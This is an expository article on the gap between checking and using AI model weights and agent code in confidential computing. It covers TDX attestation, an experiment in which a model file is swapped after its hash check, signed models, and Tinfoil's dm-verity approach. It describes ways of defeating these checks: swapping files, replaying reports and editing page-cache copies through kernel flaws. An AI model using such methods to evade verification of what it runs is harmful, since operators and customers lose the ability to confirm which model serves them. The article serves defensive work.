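# Keeping verified AI model weights and agent code unchanged between the check and the run

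## What a hash check proves and when it stops proving it

In computer security, a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between when a program checks something and when it acts on the result. If anyone can change the thing in between, the check no longer applies to what the program uses. In the early 1990s, for example, the BSD Unix mail program chose a name for a temporary file in one step and opened the file in another, so a second program could put a different file under that name in the meantime.

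AI services face the problem with much larger objects. An operator may promise that a server runs a particular model, perhaps one that an outside evaluator tested or a customer approved for confidential records. The model's computations depend on its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The actions it can take depend on its agent code, which consists of the surrounding program, tool definitions, system prompt and settings. The promise holds only if somebody checks the weights and agent code and the server then runs those same bytes.

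Li, Ma and Yan built a server of this kind in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). A cloud operator supplies the machine, a model owner supplies an adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a public base model), and a client sends private text. Before sending the machine anything secret, the owner and the client each want proof that it is running the approved service.

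### Digests, measured boot and the TPM

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one. So whoever approves a model can compute h = H(b₀) for the approved bytes b₀ and publish h. Anyone who later hashes a file and gets h can conclude that the file contained exactly b₀ when they hashed it.

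A remote client cannot do the hashing, because the file sits on someone else's machine, and a corrupted server could send back h without hashing anything. Measured boot is the usual answer. As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the digest (a "measurement") somewhere that later software cannot edit. On many computers that place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of special registers. Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation*, trace its security to two properties. Software can reach the registers only through a fixed interface, and the registers reset only at boot. In between, every new measurement m enters by hashing it together with the old value:

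r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software that starts later can add to this record but cannot erase an entry, because nobody knows how to pick a measurement that sets the register to a chosen value. The chip can sign the register values for an outsider to read, and these values describe the software as it was when it loaded.

In Secure Boot, a bootloader in read-only memory checks the signature on the next piece of code and doesn't run it if the signature is invalid. Measured boot doesn't block any code, but leaves a record for someone else to judge.

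### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A TPM does not block the machine's owner from accessing what runs on it. In a cloud, the owner runs the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and controls their memory, so the owner can ordinarily read or alter anything inside them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that removes this access. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software, lists the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code inside as the only parts one has to trust. Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and each protected machine is called a trust domain. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), only Intel's TDX module and the trust domain itself may read or write the domain's memory.

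Remote attestation sends the measurements to a remote verifier. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes how TDX does this. The hardware computes a 48-byte digest of the domain's firmware when it creates the domain, and that value stays fixed for the domain's lifetime. Four more registers accept further measurements and, like those of a TPM, can only be extended, not overwritten. A signed report, the "quote", contains all five values and 64 bytes that the caller supplies. A chain of certificates links the signature to Intel, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains, and the verifier compares the five values with the ones it approves.

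In the service of Li and colleagues, the hardware's measurements identify a fixed software image, and a program in that image then hashes the model files. The hashes must cover more than the weights. A different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) would turn the same sentence into different input, and a changed scaling setting could leave the adapter with no effect.

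A valid report shows only that the environment started with the expected code. *They don't care about this* defines the measurement as a hash of the initial code and data, but then says that successful verification confirms that the environment "is executing the expected code", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) find the same problem throughout current practice, where operators verify a machine at boot and assume that it stays unchanged.

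### From the stored file to the computation

The approved model starts as a file on a disk or in a remote store, and whoever runs that storage can replace it at any time. If they replace it before the check, the new file's digest won't match the approved one, and the server can refuse to load the model.

In a cloud, the disk that a server reads from is usually a virtual device controlled by the host. The host can return the approved bytes when the server hashes a file and different bytes the next time the server reads it. A program that hashes the file and then reopens it to load the model reads it twice, and the digest covers only the first read. Linux's dm-verity feature checks each block on every read for this reason.

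The page cache is the operating system's in-memory copy of file contents. It often hides the problem, because the later read comes from the cache and returns the bytes that the program hashed. But the operating system drops cached pages when memory runs short. Spina and colleagues put large weight files at over 100 gigabytes, and the system may drop the first pages of such a file before the program has hashed the last. The loader then has to read the dropped pages from disk again. An administrator inside the machine can change the cached copy with an ordinary write to the file, without waiting for pages to be dropped.

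How the program loads the file determines whether later changes to the file can reach the program's memory. If the program copies the file into a private buffer, later changes don't affect the copy. If it maps the file instead, the operating system fills in each page when the program accesses it, possibly long after the check. In either case, software with enough privilege on the same machine can directly change the loaded data, as well as program code already in memory.

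The driver then copies the weights to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Loaders often convert them to another number format or split them across several GPUs, so the bytes that arrive no longer hash to h even when nothing is wrong. A GPU with a confidential-computing mode issues its own attestation report. Spina and colleagues list its contents as the GPU model, the firmware and driver versions and the status of that mode, but not a digest of the weights. Li and colleagues avoid copying the weights to a GPU by running all inference on the CPU, inside the trust domain.

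Finally, the processor computes with the weights. For a conventional dense model, it reads practically all of them to produce each token (roughly, a word fragment). "Use" is therefore a series of reads that may continue for weeks, and a change to the weights at any point affects every answer after it.

### The condition for safe use

Let b(t) be the bytes at time t, in whatever place the program reads them from. The check establishes

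H(b(t_check)) = h, and therefore b(t_check) = b₀.

Safe use needs something further:

b(t_use) = b(t_check), for every moment t_use at which the computation reads the bytes.

The second line does not follow from the first. A stronger hash function would not help, because the equation it strengthens contains only t_check. If the loader converts the weights, the computation should read the correctly converted form of b(t_check), and one also has to trust the conversion program.

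Checking again at the end also doesn't prove that the software stayed unchanged between checks. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy consumption. An attacker changes the sensor software after one check, sends false readings through the billing period, and restores the approved software just before the next scheduled attestation, so both checks pass. The malware doesn't need to know the schedule, because the attestation request arrives over an untrusted channel and the malware can erase itself when it detects one.

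### Tampering, replacement and replay

If the storage operator swaps the model file on Monday and the server hashes it on Tuesday, the digest differs from h and the check detects the swap. But if the server hashes the approved file at noon on Tuesday and the operator swaps it a minute later, before the server loads it, the server runs the wrong model even though every digest and signature is correct. Replacement after the check is the check-to-use gap in the strict sense.

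An operator can also replay an old attestation report. For example, the server runs the expected software on Monday, and the operator saves that day's report. On Tuesday, the operator runs other software and sends the client Monday's report, which is genuine but out of date.

A nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier picks anew for each request, prevents an old report from being reused. The machine must include the nonce in the signed report. On TDX, it can go in the 64 bytes that the caller fills in. A report from Monday contains Monday's nonce, so the verifier rejects it on Tuesday.

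How much more a nonce achieves depends on where it enters the calculation. On the small devices that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon study, it goes into the digest of the memory itself:

MAC_K(Chal ‖ AR)

Here Chal is the nonce and MAC_K is a digest that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. The device has to read its memory after the nonce arrives, so the result reflects the memory's contents at about that time. On a TPM or a TDX machine, the nonce affects only the signature, and the signed register values may date from boot.

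IETF's *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, is explicit about this limit. A matching nonce shows that the machine signed its claims after the verifier generated the number. The values in those claims may be much older. For the age of a measured value the verifier has to add up two intervals:

(t_appraised − t_nonce sent) + (t_signed − t_measured)

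The verifier can measure the age of the report with its own clock, but it has to rely on the machine for the age of the measurements. If a server booted sixty days ago and answers within a second, its report is at most a second old, but the measurements in it were taken at boot and are sixty days old. Even a fresh measurement would not guarantee that the machine is still unchanged when the verifier reads the report. As the IETF architecture also notes, the machine's state can change immediately after it generates the report.

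The literature review *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) wrongly calls nonces the common countermeasure to TOCTOU attacks. It uses the term for two different attacks. One passage describes an attacker who modifies code after it reaches memory and before it runs, which is a check-to-use gap. The conclusion describes an attacker who saves a valid snapshot and presents it later as current, which is replay. Of the two, a nonce stops only replay. The review cites Francillon and colleagues for its claim, but where they discuss the load-time swap, they propose a hardware signature check of the code, which works only if the hardware checks the copy that will run. They also state that a successful attestation does not guarantee that an adversary cannot modify the device afterwards.

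### Who could make the swap

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | What should stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Storage operator | Stored files and the bytes that each disk read returns | Memory of the running machine |
| Host or hypervisor | The above, network traffic, and the memory of ordinary virtual machines | Memory inside a TEE |
| Privileged user inside the machine | Files, page cache, process memory, and GPU memory through the driver | Measurements already in the registers; pages that a lower layer keeps read-only |
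| Person with physical access | Potentially memory chips, connections between chips and the hardware itself | Whatever physical tamper resistance protects |

Designs differ most in which of these people they leave out of the threat model. Li and colleagues assume the attacker controls the host, the hypervisor, the external storage and the network. They trust the operating system, the application and the inference library inside the trust domain, so their claim doesn't cover an attacker who already has administrator rights there. Spina and colleagues consider an insider who has valid deployment credentials and injects compromised software. Isolation from the host doesn't protect against that person. Banks and colleagues report that attestation protocols typically disregard three kinds of physical attacker: those who measure side effects such as power consumption, those who extract secrets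 from a captured device, and those who alter the device's hardware.

The assumed attacker also determines which component can protect the weights and code. A hypervisor is well placed to block writes by a rogue administrator inside a virtual machine, but a client who does not trust the cloud operator cannot rely on it, because the operator controls the hypervisor.

### Three kinds of defence

One option is to have a mechanism outside the program's control block every change to the verified bytes from the check until the last use. This keeps b(t) constant, so the condition holds. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon grant that read-only memory would trivially prevent infection of their sensors, but reject it because it would also rule out software updates. They add that blocking writes only while the device runs would still leave it open to anyone who can reprogram it by hand. The objection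 about updates matters less for a model server, because weights don't need to change while a fixed model is serving, and a new version can be installed as a new approved file with a restart. Agent code is harder to protect this way because its tools and settings may change during ordinary work.

A program can also use the same bytes it checked. It reads the file once into its own memory, then hashes and runs that copy, so there is no later disk read to intercept. Li and colleagues combine this with a read-only software image. The authenticated encryption that Spina and colleagues recommend for large weight files can serve the same purpose. Decryption verifies the data as it produces the readable weights, so the server doesn't need a separate hashing pass at boot, provided the program uses none of the data until verification succeeds. However, anyone who can write to the program's memory after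 the check can still change the model.

The remaining option is to leave the bytes writable and detect changes, either by measuring them again or by having hardware log each modification. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon call their version of this retrospective, because the verifier can learn how long the memory has been in its current state. A utility can use that information to decide which meter readings to discard and then correct an energy bill. It is less useful when an agent running on altered weights has already sent a payment or deleted files.

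## A model file replaced between the hash check and the load: an experiment on Intel TDX

After hashing a model file, a server still has to load the model into the library that will run it. It can pass the library the bytes it hashed, or pass the file's location and let the library read the file again. Li and colleagues built a loader of each kind for their TDX service and gave both the same hash checks. They replaced the model file at different moments to see which bytes the library would load.

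The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a public language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and loaded on top of it a private adapter trained to extract booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. The inference library was OpenVINO. One version of its loading function takes a path to the model, and another takes a text description of the model, a tokenizer and an array of weights that is already in memory.

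### Two loaders with the same check

In outline, the in-memory loader keeps the bytes that it hashed and builds the model from them:

```
for name in approved_names:
    data = read(folder, name)
    if H(data) != approved_digest[name]: stop
    files[name] = data
model = build_from_memory(files)
```

The path loader runs the same check but keeps nothing from it:

```
for name in approved_names:
    data = read(folder, name)
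    if H(data) != approved_digest[name]: stop
model = build_from_path(folder)      # reads the files again
```

Suppose the folder holds the approved weights b₀ and someone can still write to it. Both loaders read b₀, compute H(b₀) and find that it matches the approved digest. Then someone replaces the file with b₁. The in-memory loader builds the model from the b₀ it already holds, without opening the folder again. The path loader calls the library, which opens the path and reads b₁. No error appears, because the only hash comparison succeeded before the file was replaced.

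Both loaders verify that the bytes they check have the expected hash, H(b(t_check)) = h. Safe use also requires that the bytes loaded are the bytes that were checked, b(t_use) = b(t_check). The path loader reads the file twice, so it meets this second condition only if the file doesn't change between the two reads.

Hashing and loading the model through one open file would only partly fix the path loader. Putting a different file under the same name would no longer work, but an attacker could still overwrite the open file's contents.

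The in-memory loader also requires the file names to match the approved list exactly before it hashes anything, so nobody can add an extra file. After building the weight array, it hashes the array to confirm that the conversion did not change the content. The tokenizer and its settings come from checked bytes too. The adapter arrives encrypted. The service decrypts it inside the trust domain and builds it directly from memory, so the decrypted weights are never stored in an ordinary file outside that domain.

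Li and colleagues also disabled swap and compilation caching, two features that could have loaded unchecked bytes from disk. Swap lets the operating system move part of a program's memory to disk and read it back later. With compilation caching, the library saves a compiled form of the model and loads it on the next start. The approved digests cover the original files but not the cached compiled form.

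### Replacement before and after the check

Li and colleagues ran the tests on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GiB of memory. For the replacement tests, they used a setup with a writable model folder instead of the fixed image they propose for the real service. They started 96 fresh processes in 12 paired blocks and collected 1,080 answers.

| When the base-model file changed | In-memory loader | Path loader |
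|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 outputs, all matching the path loader's | 180 outputs, all matching the in-memory loader's |
| Before the check | Refused to load | Refused to load |
| After the check | 180 of 180 outputs unchanged | 180 of 180 outputs changed |

The outputs can show which file the library loaded because the model always picked its most probable next token. The same weights and input should therefore give the same answer every time, as they did in the runs without a replacement.

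When the model file was replaced before the check, all 24 processes stopped before any client sent input. The digest check therefore worked in both loaders, and the path loader failed only because it read the file again after the check.

The 180 changed outputs appear to come from 12 cases in which the path loader read a replaced file, each producing 15 changed answers, rather than from 180 separate attacks. The totals fit a design with 12 blocks of eight processes, where two processes in each block refused to load and the other six answered 15 requests each (12 × 6 × 15 = 1,080). Twelve cases are enough to show a mechanical effect like this one, since the loader reads whatever file the path leads to.

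Li and colleagues chose when to swap the file, so their result doesn't show how often an attacker would hit the right interval by chance. A host that controls the virtual disk wouldn't have to guess, because it receives each read request.

The replacement file was also easy to notice because it changed every answer. Google warns that someone who tampers with a model can add behaviour that appears only on specific inputs, and such a file could have left all 180 test outputs unchanged. Comparing outputs between different machines is an even weaker test. Without any tampering, the CPU service and a GPU running the same adapter, which differed in hardware, software and number format, produced identical text for only 310 of 400 dialogues.

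In the tests with an early replacement, the adapter's owner had already sent the decryption key by the time the loader refused the base model. In two other boots, Li and colleagues changed the program or the boot settings, so the measurements no longer matched, and neither the owner nor the client sent anything secret. A remote party can compare measurements before it releases a secret, but a bad model file is detected only when a program inside the machine hashes it.

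Even a correct adapter file may have no effect on the output. In each of three processes, Li and colleagues ran 48 requests with the adapter on, with it off, and with it loaded but its contribution set to zero. Switching the adapter on changed the output in all 144 comparisons, while the other two settings always gave the same output as each other. Setting the contribution to zero doesn't change the file's digest, so a hash check can't detect it. The fixed service therefore offers no way to change that setting.

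### A path that cannot change

Li and colleagues also tested both loaders in a read-only image. The image contains the application, its libraries and the model files in SquashFS, a file system that Linux can read but not modify. The bootloader copies the whole image into memory as an initial RAM disk, and the boot process measures it. The path loader was as safe as the in-memory loader here. The two loaders' outputs agreed in all 144 pairs, and all 24 attempts to write to the model files failed.

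The files sit in the trust domain's memory, so there is no later disk read in which the host could supply different bytes. The operating system inside the domain also refuses writes to them.

The 24 write attempts came from the unprivileged account that runs the service. They suggest that an attacker who took over the server program could not edit its model files, but they don't cover attacks by an administrator or someone who controls the kernel. An administrator could, for example, mount another file system over the model folder, and the path would then lead to different files even though the image had not changed. Li and colleagues strip the server process of its privileges, restrict kernel module loading, and restrict process tracing, which could give one program access to another's memory. The guest kernel enforces all of these rules. TDX keeps the host out of the domain's memory, but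 software inside the domain enforces the ban on writing.

The bootloader could also have a gap between check and use if it measured one copy of the image and started another. Li and colleagues read the relevant source code of GRUB, their bootloader, and concluded that the contents it measures are the ones it passes on in memory. They did not try to swap the image between those two steps.

### Loading time and the limits of the test

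To compare loading times, Li and colleagues booted the trust domain 12 times and ran both loaders in each boot, in a balanced order. The in-memory loader took 1.08 times as long as the path loader to get from process start to a usable model (95% interval 0.90 to 1.30). The median times in the service were 6.17 seconds for the in-memory loader and 5.62 seconds for the path loader.

Because the interval includes 1, the data do not establish whether loading from memory is slower or the two methods are equally fast. Loading from memory could take 10% less time or 30% more. The first process after each boot loaded more slowly than later ones, which probably widened the interval. Once the model was ready, the choice of loader made little difference to request time, which averaged 1.445 seconds with the in-memory loader and 1.447 seconds with the path loader.

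These times may not carry over to large models. The base-model files in the experiment total about 393 MiB, while Spina and colleagues describe weight files of over 100 gigabytes, at least 240 times that size. At that scale, the memory needed for a private copy could matter more than the loading time. When swap is off, a private copy has to stay in memory even if memory runs short, unlike cached file pages. The experiment also ran only on a CPU, so it did not test the additional copy that a GPU server makes.

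The platform's attestation reports listed it as out of date. Li and colleagues wrote two policies, and the stricter one, which requires an up-to-date platform, rejected all six reports they applied it to. They ran the experiments under a policy that accepts the out-of-date status. A customer who insisted on current firmware would not have sent this machine any secrets.

Secure Boot was also off, so a modified image could start, and the client and the owner had to detect it from the measurements. Both loaders also need an uncompromised guest kernel, because the kernel supplies the bytes that the loader hashes and controls the memory that holds the verified copy.

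### Signed models and the same gap

Someone who downloads a model from a public catalogue usually has no attested image, but may have a signature. The signature identifies who approved the file, which a digest alone doesn't do. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher lists the model's files with a digest for each and signs the list, so one signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.

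The publisher can sign the model with an ordinary private key or with Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a publisher using Sigstore proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, so a company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs an unauthorised model in its name.

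Large publishers already sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for verifying the signatures on its Granite models.

The software that implements the format, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents, verifies a model in two steps. It checks the signature on the list, then hashes the model files again and compares the results with the list. A program that uses it would typically do this:

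```
verify(model_path, signature_path)   # hashes the files
model = load(model_path)             # reads the files again
```

This version adds a signature to the path loader. The signature gives the program better evidence that the publisher approved the digests, but the program still reads the files twice. In the examples for Sigstore's *model_signing*, the verification call takes two paths and returns no model bytes, so a program that follows these examples has to open the files again to load them.

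The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, says that a valid signature shows that nobody tampered with the files between signing and verification. It advises users to verify as close to use as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory. That shortens the time between the check and the load, but a storage operator can still return different bytes on the next read. Elsewhere the paper makes a broader claim, that signing guarantees that nobody modified the "consumed artifacts", which is true only if the program consumes the bytes it verified.

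Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that follows the same sequence. Kubernetes runs programs in containers across many machines and groups related containers into "pods". The tool adds a small container to each pod that the user has labelled for checking. This container verifies the model on a storage volume and exits. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start. Otherwise, the main container starts and reads the model from the same volume.

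The model could change after the check, although Sigstore concludes that only verified models ever run. The example configuration does not mark the volume as read-only, and the same post describes another pod with access to the volume, for signing models inside the cluster. A read-only setting in the main container would prevent that container from changing the model, but would not restrict the signing pod or whoever operates the storage. The tool also checks the model only when Kubernetes creates the pod, so a server that reloads its model a week later reads whatever the volume contains by then.

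Li and colleagues tested their own loaders, not Sigstore's Model Validation Operator, so the conclusion about that tool is inferred from the order of its steps. Sigstore calls the tool an early proof of concept, but Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce a Model Validation Operator as a new feature of its signing product.

A signature check can avoid the gap if the loader reads each file once, compares its digest with the signed list and builds the model from the same memory. Google and Sigstore both want to build verification into machine-learning frameworks, so that developers don't have to call it themselves. That would put the check and the load in the same software, but the gap would remain if the framework verified the file at a path and then opened the path again to load it.

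Loading by path is also safe if nobody can change the files at that path. An operator can put them in a measured read-only image, as Li and colleagues did. Alternatively, the loader can copy them to a folder that only it can write to, verify the copy and load from there. Verifying only the original would be unsafe, because someone could replace it between the check and the copying.

A private copy of a very large model takes a lot of memory or disk space. The signing format helps somewhat because a publisher can list separate digests for portions of a large file. A loader could then read, check and load one portion at a time. Operators can also leave the model on a read-only disk and have the operating system check each block whenever the library reads it.

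## Checking weights on every disk read: Tinfoil's Modelwrap

The company Tinfoil serves AI models from confidential virtual machines, which it calls enclaves. Its customers can't see the machine that answers them, so they want evidence that it loads the published weights rather than, for example, a lower-precision copy that costs less to run. In the experiment on Intel TDX, the path loader failed because it hashed the model files in one pass and read them again in another. Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool avoids the separate pass (Tinfoil, 2026). It packages a model as a read-only disk, and the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine checks each block when reading it from that disk.

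### Weights that arrive after the launch measurement

When one of Tinfoil's enclaves starts, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the initial file system. The inference server (often vLLM, an open-source program) reads the weights from a disk once the machine is running, so a report that covered only the boot software would be the same whatever weights the disk held.

Li and colleagues solved this by putting their small model inside the measured image. Tinfoil considered doing the same, but most of its image is software that every model needs, and it preferred to maintain one image and attach different model disks to it. The attestation therefore has to cover a digest of the weights that the machine will load and the code that will reject any other weights, both of which are already present at boot.

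The kernel needs a way to check one block without reading the rest of the model. A single digest of the whole model would not work well, because the kernel would have to read all the data before it could confirm that the first block was correct.

### A hash tree for 140 GB of weights

A Merkle tree provides this. To build one, a program splits the data into blocks of equal size and hashes each block. It then groups the resulting digests into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one digest, the root hash, is left. Changing any bit of the data changes the root hash.

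The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* specifies the version that Modelwrap uses. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the hash function is SHA-256, which produces 32-byte digests, and every block has 4,096 bytes. One hash block therefore holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 digests. The digest of a block d is

H(s ‖ d)

where s is the salt, a fixed public string that Tinfoil derives from the model's name and revision.

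Tinfoil uses a model of 140 GB as its example. Dividing 140 billion bytes by 4,096 gives about 34 million blocks, and each level above them has about 128 times fewer:

| Level | Number of blocks | Contents of each block |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 4,096 bytes of the model disk |
| Hash level 1 | 267,029 | Digests of up to 128 data blocks |
| Hash level 2 | 2,087 | Digests of up to 128 level-1 blocks |
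| Hash level 3 | 17 | Digests of up to 128 level-2 blocks |
| Hash level 4 | 1 | Digests of the 17 level-3 blocks |

The digest of the single block at level 4 is the root hash. The four hash levels take 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the data, which agrees with the 0.8% Tinfoil measured. The percentage hardly depends on the size of the model, because 1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … equals 1/127.

Suppose the host changes one weight in data block 20,000,001, counting from zero. When the server reads that part of the file, the kernel fetches the block, hashes it and compares the result with the digest stored in level-1 block 156,250. The two digests differ, so the kernel returns an input/output error and the server never receives the altered bytes.

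The host also controls the disk that holds the hash tree, so it could write the new digest into level-1 block 156,250. That block would then no longer match its digest in level-2 block 1,220. The host could update that digest too, then the ones in block 9 at level 3 and the single block at level 4. But the altered tree would have a different root hash, and the kernel doesn't take the root hash from the disk. To succeed, the host would have to find different data with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

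To check one block, the kernel needs at most that block and four hash blocks, about 20 KB in total. Neighbouring blocks share hash blocks, so when the server reads a file from start to finish, nearly all the work is computing one hash per data block.

When the kernel reads a block from disk into memory, it hashes that copy and gives the same copy to the server, so b(t_check) and the bytes the server receives are the same. A host gains nothing by returning approved bytes on the first read and altered bytes on the next, because the kernel checks the second read too.

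This depends on how the operator configures dm-verity. With the option `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still passes it on. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel verifies each data block only on the first read. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this second option detects only tampering that happens while the system is off. Against a malicious host, it would bring back the gap between check and use, because the kernel would accept whatever the host supplied on later reads of the same block. A client therefore has to approve both the root hash and the code that sets up dm-verity.

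### From the root hash to the client

The root hash has to reach the kernel by a route that the host can't alter. In its original description of Modelwrap, Tinfoil puts it on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the kernel receives at boot and that the launch measurement includes. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a chain with one more step:

measured command line → digest of the configuration file → root hash → every block of the model disk

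The boot process first compares the configuration file with the digest on the command line. It then mounts the model disk, using the root hash from the file, and starts the server.

Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example for Gemma 4 31B, a public model from Google. The configuration entry lists the exact revision on Hugging Face (a public model repository), the root hash, and the data size of 62,578,683,904 bytes, or exactly 15,277,999 blocks. The disk also has a header with settings such as the salt and the size, but the kernel doesn't verify it. Tinfoil's software ignores the header and derives these settings from the attested configuration, so the host can't influence the check by editing the header.

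The same file fixes the digest of the container image and the command that starts the server, including the path it loads the model from. Otherwise, the server could load another model from somewhere else even while the kernel checked every block of the right disk.

Anyone can run Modelwrap on the same public revision and compare the root hash. Tinfoil fixes the versions of its packaging tools and the layout of the files, because a difference in either would change the root hash even if the weights were the same. An owner of private weights can publish the root hash without the weights, which lets outsiders see whether the model has changed but not which model it is.

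On Tinfoil's shared service, the customer's software normally verifies a router, which runs in its own enclave, and the router verifies the enclave that runs the model. The router's program specifies which public repository belongs to each model, but it takes the expected measurement from the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would accept it, though the release would appear in a public log. A customer who needs one particular model still has to look up the release that the router reports and compare its root hash with the one they approved.

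The technique is older than Modelwrap. According to Tinfoil, Android has used dm-verity to check its system partition since 2013. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for the operating-system images of confidential containers. In Microsoft's version, the root hash goes on the kernel command line or into the initial file system, and the kernel halts the machine when it reads a block that fails the check.

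### Build times and loading times

In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, building the package took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 MB), 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB). The two large models were processed at about 0.7 GB per second. The operator has to build the package only once for each version of a model.

Verification slows loading every time the server starts with nothing in memory. On a fast solid-state drive, Tinfoil found that reading all the model files took about 80% longer with verification, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. Tinfoil calls this the worst case because the server has to read every block from the disk and check it.

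Newer Linux kernels should reduce the time that verification adds to loading. Biggers (2025) proposed a change to the kernel's *dm-verity* feature that hashes two data blocks at once on processors that support it. He measured about 35% more throughput when reading from a cold cache, but noted that the gain is hard to measure because results vary a lot between runs. Tinfoil says that Linux 6.19 includes this improvement and that the company plans to use it. If Tinfoil's machines got the full gain, loading with verification would take about a third longer than without it (1.8 / 1.35 ≈ 1.33), instead of 80% longer.

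After the server has copied the weights to GPU memory, it no longer reads the disk, so inference runs at full speed, according to Tinfoil. But dm-verity checks data only when it is read from disk, so it can't detect a later change to the copy on the GPU. Tinfoil relies on the GPU's confidential-computing mode to protect that copy. During boot, the enclave checks that each NVIDIA GPU is in this mode, and it does not start if the check fails.

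### Authenticated encryption as an alternative

Spina and colleagues recommend protecting model weights with authenticated encryption, which checks them during decryption instead. They claim this gives "equivalent integrity assurance" to hashing the files at boot, which they consider too slow.

Authenticated encryption uses a secret key K to turn the weights W into unreadable data C and a short tag T. Decryption works like this:

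Dec_K(N, A, C, T) = W if the tag is valid, and an error otherwise

N is a number that the owner uses only once with each key. A is optional text that the tag protects but does not need to be secret, such as the model's name and version. Someone who changes C without knowing K can't produce a matching tag, so a storage operator who alters the encrypted file causes an error.

A valid tag shows that somebody with the key encrypted this data, while a matching root hash shows that the data is one particular sequence of bytes. The difference matters if the owner has encrypted several versions under one key, because the storage operator could supply an old version with its old tag and decryption would succeed. Including the version in A prevents this if the loader accepts only the expected version. Spina and colleagues also recommend recording the digest as attestation evidence. A verifier could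 then detect the old version by comparing that digest with the approved one.

Anyone who has the key can also encrypt different weights and give them a valid tag. A root hash has no key to steal, and a customer can use it to check a public model without asking the owner for anything. However, encryption keeps the weights secret, which dm-verity alone does not.

The argument about speed applies to hashing a whole file before the service starts, but not in the same way to dm-verity, which hashes each block when the server reads it. Decryption also has to process every byte of the weights, so an operator who does not need secrecy would have to measure whether dm-verity or decryption is faster.

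Whether the assurance is equivalent also depends on where the program puts the decrypted weights. If it keeps them in its own memory and builds the model from there after the tag check passes, it is equivalent to the in-memory loader of Li and colleagues. But a program that writes them to a temporary file and gives the inference library the path has the same weakness as the path loader, because the tag covers the encrypted file and can't be used to detect a change to the temporary one.

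This arrangement is realistic. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* requires that weights be readable only in protected CPU and GPU memory, but it allows temporary readable files inside the confidential machine, which the system deletes at shutdown. It also permits storage on an encrypted disk inside the machine if the operator's policy allows it. These rules keep the weights secret from the host, but they don't by themselves stop other software in the machine from changing a temporary file between decryption and loading.

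Putting the decrypted copy on an encrypted disk may not keep it intact either. AES-XTS, a common disk encryption method, has no authentication tag. If the host changes the encrypted data, the machine decrypts it to different bytes and reports no error. Even a disk with tags can be open to replay. Tinfoil offers customers writable encrypted volumes with integrity protection, but says in its architecture documentation that the host can still restore older sectors or an older copy of the whole disk. If an operator replaced one version of a model with another on such a volume, the host could bring back parts of the old version.

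The claim of Spina and colleagues therefore holds for the decrypted bytes at the moment of decryption. To extend it to loading, the operator has to keep those bytes in private memory or check them again on each read. Tinfoil checks them on each read for private models. The encrypted version of Modelwrap uses AES-XTS for secrecy and dm-verity for integrity. The kernel decrypts each block and then checks the decrypted bytes against the hash tree, so the disk holds no unprotected copy for the server to read later.

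### Changes to blocks already in the page cache

dm-verity hashes a block when the kernel first brings it into the page cache, and doesn't check it again when later reads come from the cache. "Every disk read" is therefore less than every read by the server.

This normally causes no problem, because the file system is read-only and the kernel refuses writes to its files. But some kernel flaws have let users change the cached copy. The SANS Internet Storm Center traces these flaws back to Dirty COW in 2016, which let an attacker modify read-only files in memory if two operations happened at just the right time. Dirty Pipe followed in 2022 and, according to InfoQ (2026), let a user without special privileges put data into the cached pages of read-only files.

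Researchers disclosed several more such flaws in the spring of 2026, starting with Copy Fail on 29 April. *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists kernels from version 4.17 onwards as affected. An unprivileged user could change four bytes of their choice in the cached copy of any file they could read, without having to time the attack. The flaw was in the part of the kernel that performs authenticated encryption for other programs. An attacker could call that code directly, so the attack worked whether or not the victim's own software used encryption.

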